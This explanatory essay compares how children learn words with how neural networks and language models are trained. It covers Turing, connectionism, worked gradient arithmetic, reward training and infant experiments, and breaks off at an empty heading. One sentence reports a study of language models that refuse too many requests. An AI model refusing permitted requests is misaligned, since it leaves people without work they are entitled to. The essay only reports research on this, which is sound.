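# Children's learning and neural network training: how far the comparison explains what a model knows

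## What is being compared, and why?

People often explain how artificial intelligence (AI) learns by comparing it with a child. A small child points at a cat and says "dog", a parent answers "no, that's a cat", and after a few such corrections the child gets it right. A computer program that sorts photographs can also label a cat "dog". A training procedure compares that label with the right one and changes the program slightly, and after a great many such changes the program gets it right too. Nobody can say exactly where in the child or the program the lesson is stored.

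Comparing neural network training to a child's learning is helpful as a first explanation because it corrects the idea that a programmer typed in everything an AI system can do. But the comparison combines three claims. The first is that child and program both learn from a signal that they got something wrong. The second is that both end up with knowledge that nobody wrote in as rules, since no parent recites a definition of "cat" that excludes every dog, and no engineer programs one. The third is that nobody understands how either one stores what it has learned.

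One of these claims can be true of a learner when another is false. A spelling checker learns from correction when its user clicks "add to dictionary", but it stores the new word in a list that anyone can read. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. For correction, researchers have to record what parents say after a child's mistake and whether the child's speech changes, then compare this with the procedure that changes the program. For rules, they have to test both learners on cases new to both, where memorised answers don't help. For storage, they have to look inside brains and programs. The claim about storage is also an odd basis for a likeness, because it describes what investigators don't know. In 1850 nobody understood what powers the sun or what causes malaria, but that didn't make the two alike.

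### Networks, weights and representations

The program in the example is a neural network, which consists of many simple units with connections between them. *Connectionist approaches to language learning* (Westermann, Ruh and Plunkett, 2009) describes how each unit adds up the activation (a number) it receives from other units, transforms the sum, and passes the result on. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another, and training consists of changing the weights.

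One example is a network that learns the past tense of English verbs. Its weights start out random, so when it receives "walk" in numerical form, its output is nonsense. The training procedure measures how far that output is from "walked" and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times with other verbs. Because the same weights have to work for every verb, the network cannot easily learn the verbs one by one, and it picks up regularities instead. It can then produce past tenses for verbs that were not in its training, though some of them are wrong. For example, a network that has learned "swam" may turn "bring" into "brang".

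Engineers call a trained network a model. A language model is a network trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is usually a word or part of a word. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (2025), a copyright case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California explained in serviceable lay terms that the model learns statistical relationships among words from an immense amount of text, and writes by predicting which words are most likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that have had further training.

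The story of the cat and the dog fits a language model less well than it fits a program that sorts photographs. During the long first stage of training, no parent corrects the model, and the "right answer" is whatever word the writer put next. This complicates the claim about correction. Westermann and colleagues report that using such networks as models of children has been controversial, because the usual training procedure needs a right answer for every attempt and children often get no explicit feedback. They suggest prediction as a possible solution. A child who expects to hear "eated" and hears "ate" can notice the mismatch without anyone correcting her.

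*Neural network models of language acquisition and processing* (Frank, Monaghan and Tsoukala) describes the training differently again, saying that networks receive no negative evidence. Negative evidence is information that something the learner said, or might say, is wrong. The two descriptions are compatible, because a network that predicts the next word gets an error signal at every word, but nobody shows it a bad sentence marked as bad. Saying that a network or a child "gets corrected" could therefore mean either that it gets an error signal or that it is told a sentence is wrong.

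A representation is a pattern of activity, in a network or a brain, that carries information about something. Representations come and go, but a network's weights stay the same while it is idle. Similarly, a sleeping child still knows the word "cat", although presumably nothing in her brain is representing a cat then. She has something lasting that lets her brain produce the right pattern when a cat walks in.

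The comparison should not rely much on the word "neural". Biological neurons inspired the design of these networks, but Westermann and colleagues call the artificial unit a "gross abstraction" of a real neuron. Frank and colleagues say that researchers who model the mind with networks usually claim to describe the steps by which a mind gets from input to output, not to simulate neurons.

### Turing's child machine

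The comparison is older than any of the systems people now apply it to. Near the end of the paper that proposed the imitation game as a test for machines, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered how long it would take to write a program that could play the game satisfactorily. He doubted that the program would need more than about a billion binary digits of storage. But he wrote about a thousand digits a day, and at that rate sixty people would need about fifty years to write a billion, even if they discarded nothing.

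Turing's quicker route was to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped there was so little mechanism that someone could program it. The experimenter would teach one such machine, see how well it learned, then try another design. He likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment replacing natural selection.

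Turing defined a punishment signal as one that makes whatever the machine has just done less likely to happen again, and a reward signal as one that makes it more likely. He added that these definitions don't presuppose any feelings in the machine. He experimented with one such child machine and taught it a few things, but thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

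Turing also saw that rewards and punishments convey little information. If they are the teacher's only way to communicate with the pupil, the amount of information that gets through cannot exceed their number. He gave the example of a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing and is hit for every wrong guess. The child would be hit many times before learning the poem. So Turing also wanted an "unemotional" channel through which the teacher could give orders in some language. He imagined teaching a machine English the way children are normally taught, with things "pointed out and named".

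Turing also made the claim about storage. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", while still able to some extent to predict what the pupil will do. He presented this as a consequence of teaching a machine instead of programming it, and drew no conclusion about brains. He was less committed on rules than the notebook image suggests. He allowed that one might build a complete system of logical inference into the child machine from the start, and said only that opinions may vary.

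### Knowledge in the connections

In the 1980s a group of psychologists and computer scientists made the claims about rules and storage much more definite. Their approach is called connectionism, or parallel distributed processing (PDP). *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) described a memory made of simple units that excite and inhibit one another through modifiable connections. A year later *The Appeal of PDP*, a chapter by the same two psychologists and Geoffrey Hinton, explained what such a memory implies about knowledge. Part of the chapter describes a toy network about two imaginary gangs, the Jets and the Sharks.

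The toy network has one unit for each gang member and one for each possible name, gang, age bracket, level of schooling, marital status and occupation. Connections run both ways between a person's unit and the units for his properties, while rival properties such as "single" and "married" suppress each other. When the unit for the name "Lance" is switched on, activity spreads to Lance's own unit and from there to the units for his other properties. That pattern of activity is the network's representation of Lance. The network stores only the connection strengths that allow the pattern to arise again, whereas a conventional memory would store a record of Lance and copy it out to remember him.

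The network can fill in missing facts and produce generalisations that nobody stored in it. When the modellers removed the fact that Lance is a burglar, the network filled it in because the people most like Lance are burglars. This was a guess, and it might have been wrong for another man. When they switched on only the unit for the Jets, the most active properties were being single, being in one's twenties and having a junior high school education. Nine of the fifteen Jets have each of these properties, though no single Jet is typical in every respect.

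The example is limited evidence for the claim about rules. The modellers wired this network themselves and gave every gang member his own unit, so they entered the individual facts much as they would in a table. The chapter treats it as a step towards networks in which training sets the connections and knowledge of any one thing is spread over many of them. Learning in those networks aims to find connection strengths that let the network "act as though it knew the rules". Two decades later, Westermann and colleagues still describe a network's knowledge as having no single location. On their account, any change in the weights changes what the network knows, and the same weights both hold the knowledge and do the processing.

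### Two senses of knowing

Whether a network that behaves "as though it knew the rules" does know them depends on what "know" means. In one sense, to know something is to perform reliably. A child knows the word "cat" if she uses it for cats and not for dogs, including cats she has never seen. In the other sense, to know something is to know how the performance comes about: which features she goes by, and what happens between seeing the animal and saying the word.

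People know how to do many things they can't explain. English speakers end "walked" with a *t* sound and "begged" with a *d* sound, but most could not tell you why. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik gives another example in Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*. She and her colleagues had hoped that Pixar's animators, who can make a cartoon rat look embarrassed and proud at the same time, might help explain how babies read faces. But they found that the animators work by intuition and have "no explicit idea of what it is they're doing".

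Frank and colleagues place network knowledge on the side of performance. They write that it is know-how, which the network has no way to assess. They borrow a phrase from the philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who describe such knowledge as "in the system" but not yet available "to the system". They had in mind mostly small networks that could not talk, whereas a language model will produce an explanation of its own answers on request, which raises the new question of whether that explanation is accurate.

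An outsider can also know how a performance comes about when the learner does not, as a phonetician does with "walked" and "begged". According to the claim about storage, though, even outsiders do not fully know how children or networks tell cats from dogs. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026) notes that the main source of data on linguistic abilities is still what children say and what language models do, and counts this among the striking parallels between the two. This is a parallel in how people study them, and matching performances do not show that the underlying processes match.

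### Who draws the comparison today

Language researchers use the comparison to run experiments they can't run on children. They can train a network on a hand-picked selection of sentences to see what it fails to learn, but they may not raise a child that way. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) describes language models as a "model system" for studying human language, much as fruit flies are used in genetics, and measures how vocabulary grows with input in both children and models. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) makes a weaker claim. It reports on training networks in the style of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with recordings of what young children hear. The researchers explicitly do not think GPT-2 is a good model of how children learn language, only that comparing the two might be informative.

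Bolhuis and colleagues argue in *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) that these models do not help explain what enables children to acquire language. They object to the models' energy use and to their need for vast amounts of data, where a child needs little. They also say that children pass through stages in which they use structures absent from the adult speech around them, which is quite unlike the way a model learns. Futrell and Mahowald, whose article had provoked the criticism, replied in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that many of the models linguists work with are small ones that a researcher can train from scratch in hours, sometimes on a laptop. This is a fair answer to the complaint about data and energy, but it does not address the point about stages, which only a comparison of the mistakes children and models make could settle.

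People at AI companies use the comparison for a different purpose. Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads the team shaping the character of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, likens her work to a parent's, according to Mint's *This philosopher is teaching AI to have morals*. In her interview with Valentine (2026), in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, she said that we should teach models to be good in the way we teach people to be good. She traces Claude's traits to its training, as one might trace a person's to childhood, and she has worried that Claude will turn out "a troublesome teenager". Her view concerns what to teach and in what spirit, so it could be sound even if networks and children learn in entirely different ways.

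Newspaper columnists have used the same comparison to criticize AI companies. Manila Bulletin's *Raise a child, not a god* (2025) draws on Turing to argue that they have built "adult" systems from huge amounts of text instead of letting modest ones learn by trial and error, with guidance.

The comparison has also reached the courts. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, ruling on whether Anthropic could train models on books, compared the competition that authors might face with the result of "training schoolchildren to write well". Two days later the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* called the analogy "inapt", because no schoolchild becomes a product that lets one person produce countless competing works. This objection is about what happens after the learning, so it would hold even if the claims about correction, rules and storage were all true.

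In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026), who has spent decades studying how children learn, sets the picture of AI as a digital child beside two much older tales, the golem and stone soup. She also told both tales in a talk that Alene Dawson reported for the John Templeton Foundation. The golem is a clay figure that people bring to life and then cannot control, and Gopnik thinks it is the wrong story for current AI. In the other tale, travellers promise to make soup from stones, and the villagers supply the carrots, onions and chicken that make it worth eating. Gopnik compares a language model to this soup because what is good in it came from the millions of people who wrote the text, and from those who label data and rate the model's answers. She therefore calls it a "cultural technology", like print or the library.

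A child, like a language model, gets her words from other people. Gopnik says the difference is that a two-year-old explores the world and changes her mind about it.

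## How does a correction change a neural network?

When a correction changes a neural network, an engineer can write down everything that changed, which nobody can do for a two-year-old who stops calling the cat a dog. A computer works out the change by repeating a piece of arithmetic many times, and for a small enough network anyone could do it with a pocket calculator.

### One training step

Suppose a network is being trained to sort pictures into dogs, cats and cows, and it receives a picture of a cat as a list of numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel. Activity passes through the layers of units, and the last layer produces a score for each answer, say 1.79 for dog, 1.10 for cat and 0 for cow. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives about 6, 3 and 1, then divides each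 result by their sum. The resulting probabilities are 0.6 for dog, 0.3 for cat and 0.1 for cow.

Next the procedure computes the loss, a number for how wrong the output was. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis about what single training steps do to a network, sets out the usual choice, cross-entropy. When there is one right answer, the formula is

loss = −ln(probability of the right answer)

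Here the loss is −ln 0.3, or 1.20. It would be zero if the network gave "cat" a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

The loss alone gives no hint of what to change. For that the procedure needs the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise if each score rose slightly. With softmax, the loss equals the logarithm of the sum of the powers minus the score of the right answer. The slope of the first part with respect to any score is that answer's probability. The slope of the second part is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. So

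gradient on a score = probability − target

where the target is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest. Ren compares this gap to a force, since it has both a strength and a direction.

In the example, the gradient is 0.6 for dog, −0.7 for cat and 0.1 for cow. Lowering the loss means moving the scores in the opposite direction, so a step size of 1, applied directly to the scores, changes dog by −0.6, cat by +0.7 and cow by −0.1. The probabilities become about 0.32, 0.59 and 0.09, and the loss falls from 1.20 to 0.53. "Cat" now has the highest probability. A second step on the same picture would be smaller, because the gap between the probability of "cat" and 1 has shrunk from 0.7 to 0.41.

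The scores depend on the picture and the weights, and training can change only the weights. Backpropagation calculates how each weight affects the loss. It starts from the gap at the output and works back through the layers using the chain rule of calculus. A weight's effect on the loss is its effect on the unit it feeds, multiplied by that unit's effect on the loss. One backward pass gives the gradient for every weight. A gradient step then changes all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Neuroscientists dispute whether brains do anything similar to backpropagation.

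In the last layer, each weight changes by step size × (target − probability) × the activity of the unit on its input side. Suppose two units feed the scores, one for pointed ears and one for slit pupils, though units in real networks seldom match single features this neatly. The cat picture gives them activities of 0.8 and 0.6. The connection from the ear unit to "cat" then grows by 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the one from the pupil unit by 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If the network processes the picture again, the score for "cat" is higher by 0.56 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.6 = 0.70, the same change as in the example. Connections from a unit with zero activity for this picture do not change.

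Engineers average the gradient over a batch of examples and take very small steps. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), which trained an open language model with about a billion weights, used a step size of 0.0004 in pretraining and 0.000001 in reward training. These numbers scale changes to weights, so they can't be compared directly with the step of 1 on the scores. Westermann and colleagues explain that large steps are risky because the same connections serve every example, so a big adjustment for one can undo what the network has learned from others. If the steps are too small, learning is slow and may get stuck.

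### A bare "no"

In the story of the cat and the dog, the parent supplies the right word. Suppose instead that the feedback indicates only whether the network's answer was right. The training procedure then picks an answer at random according to the network's probabilities and gives it a reward of +1 if it is right or −1 if it is wrong. The procedure calculates the step that would make the chosen answer more likely, as if that answer were the target, and multiplies the step by the reward. A reward of −1 therefore reverses the step, which makes the chosen answer less likely.

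Suppose the network picks "dog". If "dog" were the target, the scores for dog, cat and cow would change by +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. A "no" reverses the signs, so the scores change by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1, and the probabilities become about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. "Cow" has risen along with "cat", although it is as wrong as "dog". A "no" doesn't indicate which of the other answers is right, so the step raises their scores in proportion to how likely they already were. If the network had started with cow at 0.3 and cat at 0.1, the same "no" would have raised "cow" to 0.44 and "cat" to only 0.12.

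| Feedback on the cat picture | Change in scores (dog, cat, cow) | Probabilities afterwards (dog, cat, cow) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| "Cat" | −0.6, +0.7, −0.1 | 0.32, 0.59, 0.09 |
| "No", after the answer "dog" | −0.4, +0.3, +0.1 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.12 |
| "No", after the answer "cow" | +0.6, +0.3, −0.9 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.03 |

In the last row, the network picks "cow", which it does one time in ten, and gets a "no". The correction is justified, but it makes the right answer less likely than before and raises the probability of the wrong answer "dog" to 0.71. Ren calls this the squeezing effect, in which penalising an unlikely answer pushes probability towards the answer the network already favoured. *SPS* (2026) describes the same effect in the reward training of language models, where penalising a token of negligible probability hardly changes that token's probability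 but lowers that of nearly every other token except the most likely one.

Even so, a model can learn a good deal from penalties alone. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 7,500 mathematics problems using only its wrong answers. Its first-attempt success rate on the accompanying test rose from 63.2% to 75.7%. Training on right answers alone raised it to 74.1%, and two standard methods that use both raised it to 76.3% and 76.6%. The update rule in their analysis has an extra factor, the probability of the chosen token, which changes the size of each step but none of the signs.

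Zhu and colleagues conclude that the penalties refined what the model already knew. They also found that, before any of this training, the model could solve 96.9% of the test problems at least once in 256 attempts, which supports this conclusion. The right answer was nearly always among the model's likely outputs, as "cat" was for the network, so the penalties mostly had to remove competing answers. The model also produced the wrong answers itself, so they tended to be likely outputs too, and Ren's analysis predicts less squeezing in that case.

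By contrast, when the network picks "cat" and gets a "yes" (+1), its scores change exactly as they do when it is given the answer "cat". But it has to pick "cat" first, which happens three times in ten in this example and might never happen for an answer to which the network gives a probability close to zero. Turing's child had the same difficulty in guessing the text of "Casabianca".

### Pretraining on other people's text

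A language model is trained with the same loss but a much longer list of answers, since it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the training text contains "The cat slept on the sofa", the model receives "The cat slept on the", and the target is 1 for "sofa" and 0 for every other token. Each token of the text therefore provides a complete answer, as in the example where someone says "cat". At every position, the model receives the writer's preceding words, even if it would have predicted different ones.

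The target counts every word except the writer's as wrong, and no person corrects the model. The step therefore lowers the score of "bed", even though it would have been a perfectly good word.

Over many texts, if six in ten sentences with this opening continue with "sofa", the pushes up and down on its score balance when the model gives it a probability of 0.6. Pretraining thus moves the model's probabilities towards how often people write things. This includes false statements, so a text that names Sydney as the capital of Australia makes "Sydney" more likely. A parent who says "no, that's a cat" is responding to what the child said and to the animal in front of them, and pretraining has no counterpart to either.

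### Rewards for whole answers

Several stages of training usually follow. Companies publish few details for their leading models, but open research models give a good idea of the order. *WildTrace* (2026) reran the later stages of one such family, Olmo 3. The first of these stages is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example responses to people's requests, still with a cross-entropy loss. In the version that *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes, each step covers 524,288 tokens, and only the response tokens count towards the loss.

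The second stage in *WildTrace* is preference tuning. Each example consists of two responses to one request, and the procedure raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Ren reports, however, that after prolonged training both responses often become less likely, while the model's most likely token at each position becomes even more likely. Ren attributes this to squeezing that accumulates over many penalties.

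In the third stage, reward training, the model writes its own answers and the procedure scores them. This is closer to the child who says "dog" and gets a reaction. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of such methods, the score around 2022 typically came from a second model trained on people's preferences between answers. For mathematics and programming, developers have since turned to automatic checks of whether the answer is correct. Researchers have also tried rewards that imitate caregivers' reactions to children. *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such baseline.

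*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a recent experiment in which the model writes 2,048 answers at every step, 16 for each of 128 problems, with at most 1,024 tokens per answer. The procedure compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem and scales the difference. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 are right. The average is 0.25, so before scaling the right answers get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The model learns only from problems that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails, because if all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every difference is zero and the problem has no effect on the weights.

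Every token in the batch has the same weight, and all the tokens in an answer share one score. A single step can therefore involve about two million tokens but only 2,048 scores. In fine-tuning, each response token has its own target.

### Credit assignment

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which part of a learner caused an error and should therefore change. Backpropagation solves this inside the network by computing how much each weight contributed to the error at the output. But it can't identify which of a thousand tokens caused a bad answer. When the whole answer gets a single score, the training procedure has to divide the credit among the tokens before backpropagation can start, and the usual method gives every token an equal share.

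This becomes cruder as the answer gets longer. Zhang reports answers of about 500 tokens for easy mathematics problems and more than 30,000 for hard ones. Models that work as agents, using tools over many turns, can produce hundreds of thousands. If an agent makes one bad tool call at the third turn and does everything else correctly, a failing score penalises the dozens of good actions as much as the bad one.

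*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) estimated, for each token in wrong answers to mathematics problems, how much penalising it would also lower the probability of the correct answers. Many of the tokens with the largest effect were part of correct reasoning steps, including words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection". According to Ren, who worked on this study, training was steadier and the model reasoned better once the procedure stopped penalising such tokens.

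Other researchers try to give each token its own share of the credit or blame. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) uses the score of the whole answer to determine whether to reward or penalise its tokens, and varies the strength from token to token. When one answer wrongly listed "tap water" as the precipitation of a tropical rainforest, the method penalised "water" more heavily. In a good answer that changed "the Greek Empire" to "Ancient Greece", it gave a very high weight to "accurately" in the phrase "or more accurately". These examples are hand-picked, and a model might learn from the second either to name the right civilisation or merely to write "more accurately" more often.

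Zhang also proves that some cases can't be solved from the record alone. Suppose an agent takes a certain action whenever some hidden condition holds, and never otherwise, and always succeeds. The action may have helped, or it may have lowered the chance of a success that came anyway. The log of text, actions and rewards would look the same either way, so no method that uses only the log can tell whether the action helped or hurt. To find out, an experimenter would have to restore the situation as it was before the action, including whatever the log left out, and try something else.

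### One lesson, many answers

Each gradient step also changes the network's response to pictures that were not used in that step. For example, a picture of a German shepherd, which has pointed ears and round pupils, gives the ear unit an activity of 0.5 and the pupil unit an activity of 0. Before the lesson about the cat, the network gave this picture a probability of 0.80 for "dog" and 0.10 each for "cat" and "cow". The lesson strengthened the connection from the ear unit to "cat" by 0.56 and weakened the one to "dog" by 0.48. Because the ear unit's activity is 0.5, the German shepherd's score for "cat" rises by 0.28 and its score for "dog" falls by 0.24, which lowers the probability of "dog" to 0.73.

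Ren's thesis derives this for networks in general. To a close approximation, the change in a network's response to a second example depends on how far its output for the trained example was from the target, how similar the two examples are for that network, and what it currently predicts for the second. Two examples are similar in this sense when the same weights affect both outputs in similar ways, and such examples often look similar to people too. Ren demonstrated this by training a network on a single handwritten 4, using a large step to make the effect visible. The network became more likely to read a 9 as a 4, while its reading of a 0 hardly changed. Over a full course of training, such confusions between similar-looking examples build up for a while and then fade.

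Language models show the same side effects. When Ren fine-tuned models on pairs of questions and answers, the models also grew steadily more likely to answer one question with the answer to another. Ren cautiously suggests that this may explain one kind of hallucination, in which a model reuses a phrase that was right in one context in another where it is wrong. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same equation to models that refuse too many requests, to examine how training on one prompt changes the response to another. It tracks only the first token of the reply to keep the calculation manageable.

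The spread from one example to another also makes a network useful. If training on one cat changed nothing else, the network would have to be trained on every cat in the world. But the same spread causes errors such as "brang" and makes them harder to correct. A network that has already learned "swam" and similar past tenses has to change more to learn "brought" than one that has never been trained on them.

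Westermann and colleagues note that a network adapts in the same way whether its inputs stand for speech sounds, words or classes of words. The procedure doesn't refer to what the data represent, so if someone swapped the labels "cat" and "cow" throughout the training data, the calculations would work the same way. An engineer could record every change to every weight during training and still not know whether the finished network recognises cats by their ears, their pupils or the sofas they lie on.

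## How does a child work out what a word means?

An engineer who trains a network to sort animal pictures chooses the possible answers beforehand, such as dog, cat and cow, and labels each picture with the right one. A child who hears "cat" for the first time has no such list. She has to work out which part of the scene the word refers to and what else it applies to. She then has to remember the meaning, which young children find surprisingly difficult.

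### The gavagai problem

In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a stranger who doesn't know the local language. A rabbit runs by, and a local says "gavagai". The stranger will probably take this to mean "rabbit", but Smith and Yu (2008) point out in *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics* that the word could also refer to the grass, a tree, the rabbit's ears or the beauty of the whole scene.

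Pointing at a rabbit would rule out the tree as the word's meaning, but not the ears, the fur, the colour or animals in general, because the finger points at all of these at once. *Ontological Constraints on 2-Year-Olds' Induction of Word Meanings*, a doctoral thesis, gives the example of a mother who points at a cup and says "cup". She could mean a kitchen object, a thing with a flat bottom, a thing three-quarters full of liquid, the liquid itself, or the colour red. Repeating the word for the same cup would not help the child choose.

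In ordinary family life, it is often hard to tell even which object a parent is talking about. *Propose but verify* (Trueswell, Medina and colleagues, 2013) describes experiments in which people watched silent videos of parents talking to children aged 15 to 18 months. A beep or a nonsense word marked when the parent had said a particular common word, and the viewers had to guess that word. In one experiment, more than half the viewers guessed correctly for only 7% of a random selection of words and scenes. Children who tried the task did about as badly. However, the viewers may have missed things that were obvious to the child in the video.

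According to *The Scope of Usage-Based Theory*, children don't have to work out a word's meaning from a single hearing, because they can compare many situations in which they hear it. The objection is reasonable, but some children do learn something from a single hearing.

### Learning from one hearing

Carey and Bartlett (1978), in *Acquiring a Single New Word*, tested how much a child could learn from one casual mention of a word. They used "chromium" to mean olive green. A nursery teacher took each of 19 three-year-olds aside and asked for one of two trays, saying something like "Bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." The child could choose the right tray while ignoring the new word, since only one of the trays wasn't red.

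Seven to ten days later, a researcher asked each child to find the "chromium" one among nine colours. Nine of the 19 children (47%) gave an answer that counted as correct. But so did 35% of a group who had never heard the word, perhaps because olive looked like the odd colour out. With so few children, the difference could easily be due to chance. About ten weeks later, after the children had heard the word twice more, their figure rose to 63%, which still fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

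Other tests gave better evidence of learning. At the first assessment, eight children understood a task that asked which words name colours, and four of them said that "chromium" was a colour and that "tearval", a nonsense word, was not. One child called olive "crum". By the end, eight of the 19 children had apparently learned nothing, two treated "chromium" as another word for green, and only one had learned the word fully. Carey and Bartlett call the quick first step "fast mapping". It gives the child only a small part of a word's meaning, and learning the rest can take months.

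They contrast this with a dissertation by Rice, who taught 11 children of about the same age who knew no colour words. The children needed 85 trials on average to learn to say "red" for red objects. When Rice then taught them to tell "red" from "green", four had still not learned after 1,000 trials, and the others needed 430 on average. A child who already knew a colour word or two could therefore learn something from a casual mention, while children who knew none took hundreds of trials to teach.

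### Assumptions that narrow the choice

The psychologist Ellen Markman proposed that children consider only certain kinds of meaning. They assume a new word names a whole object, not a part or property of it. They extend the word to things of the same kind, so "dog" covers other dogs but not bones or leads. And they expect each object to have only one name, an assumption known as mutual exclusivity.

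Suppose a toddler sees a spoon and a garlic press, and someone asks for the "blicket". The child already knows a name for the spoon, so she picks the garlic press. From about 17 months, children who hear an unfamiliar word in this situation tend to shift their gaze from the familiar object to the unfamiliar one.

Mutual exclusivity can also mislead, because the same animal can be called "a dog", "a pet" and "Rex", so children have to learn when to give it up. In *Flexible Use of Mutual Exclusivity*, children who only heard audio recordings of the speakers did not accept that two names could overlap. The researchers conclude that children need to use contextual cues from the conversation, an ability still developing at that age.

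Another proposed bias affects which other objects children apply a name to. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed young children a small toy and called it a "dax". Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You’re A Dog* describes the toy as blue, wooden, U-shaped and about two inches square. The researchers then showed the children seven more toys. Some had the same shape but were a different size or made of cloth or sponge, while others matched the first in size and texture but not in shape. Macmillan's *Shape bias*, from a psychology textbook, reports that the children most often applied "dax" to objects of the same shape, even when the size or texture differed.

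The form of the sentence affects which feature a child uses to extend a new word to other things. Soja, Carey and Spelke (1992), in *Perception, ontology, and word meaning*, note evidence that three-year-olds extend a noun for an object to things of the same shape, but an adjective to things of the same colour or texture. They disagree with Landau and her colleagues about the reason, giving more weight to what kind of thing the child thinks she is looking at, such as a solid object or a substance.

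Researchers also dispute whether children are born with such biases or learn them. According to Grassmann (2009), Markman suggested that children assume mutual exclusivity from the start of word learning. The linguist Eve Clark instead attributed the same behaviour to principles of communication. On her account, a child may reason that a speaker who wanted the spoon would have said "spoon".

The shape bias could come from experience. More than 70% of the nouns in a typical two-year-old's vocabulary name categories whose members are alike in shape, so a child who has learned "cup", "ball" and "spoon" has good reason to use shape to work out the next noun. The figure is also consistent with an inborn bias, since children may learn these nouns first because they already attend to shape. *What does it take to learn a word* describes a shift in the field towards explanations in which children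 learn how to learn words as they go. If these explanations are right, a network might acquire similar biases from its training, whereas an engineer might have to build them in if they are inborn in children.

### Tallying or guessing

Before a child can link a word to an object, she has to find the word in a stream of speech, which has few pauses between words. Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, played infants two minutes of continuous speech made up of four invented three-syllable words. Within a word, each syllable was always followed by the same one, but any of three syllables could follow the end of a word. The infants later listened longer to sequences that ran across a word boundary than to the words themselves, so they could tell the two apart using only the order of the syllables.

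Smith and Yu tested whether infants could use similar statistics to link words with objects. A child who hears "bat" and "ball" while looking at a bat and a ball can't tell which word goes with which object. If she later hears "ball" and "dog" while looking at a ball and a dog, she can work out what "ball" means, because the ball was the only object there both times.

In one experiment, 55 infants of about 12 or 14 months saw 30 slides, each with two coloured shapes, and heard two invented words with each slide. The order of the words did not indicate which shape each word went with. The infants heard each of the six words ten times with its own shape and about twice with each of the other shapes. The training took less than four minutes. The infants then saw pairs of shapes and heard one word at a time, and 46 of the 55 looked longer, on average, at the right shape. Each age group reliably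 preferred the right shape for four of the six words.

Looking longer at a shape is weaker evidence that an infant knows a word than asking for the shape by name. It shows that she has linked the sound more strongly with one shape than with the other, but not that she treats the sound as a name. Smith and Yu also say they can't tell from their results how the infants formed these links. The infants may have strengthened and weakened many links between words and shapes, or they may have guessed a meaning for each word and changed the guess when it failed.

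Trueswell and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by tracking each guess that 15 university students made while learning 12 invented words. Each word was used in five of the 60 trials. On each trial, a student saw five pictures, heard a sentence such as "Oh look, a zud!" and clicked on the picture they thought the word referred to. The right kind of object was always among the pictures, but nobody told the students whether their guesses were right.

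Trueswell and colleagues argue that people keep one guess per word, look for confirmation, and start again if the guess fails. Suppose "zud" means "bear", but a student shown five pictures clicks on a door. The next time the word comes up, a bear is there again. A student who had kept a tally of what appeared with the word should lean towards the bear. But students who had guessed wrong chose correctly only about 20% of the time on the word's next trial, which is chance with five pictures. Their eye movements showed no sign that they remembered the correct picture either. Further experiments in which some trials had only two pictures led to the same conclusion.

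The clicking may have encouraged the students to settle on one answer, whereas the infants only watched and listened. But young children in a similar task also remembered an object they had chosen and not one that had only been present. Yurovsky, Fricker and colleagues found contrary evidence in a study with two rounds of learning. The second round included words that people had failed to learn in the first. People learned these words faster than new ones, which suggests that they had kept some partial knowledge despite their wrong answers.

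The tallying account is closer to how a network learns, because each gradient step adjusts the scores of all the possible answers at once. A student who guesses "door" and keeps nothing else from the trial learns differently from a network. People may do some of both, depending on how much they have to remember.

Even if infants can tally in the laboratory, they may not learn most of their words that way. Smith, Suanda and Yu favour the statistical account, but their paper *The unrealized promise of infant statistical word–referent learning* lists gaps in the evidence for it. Real scenes contain more than two shapes, although an infant may attend to only a few things at a time. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* explains that this narrow attention helps when the named object is the most prominent one in view. If another object stands out more, the infant may connect the word with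 the wrong thing and have to correct the mistake later.

### Following the speaker

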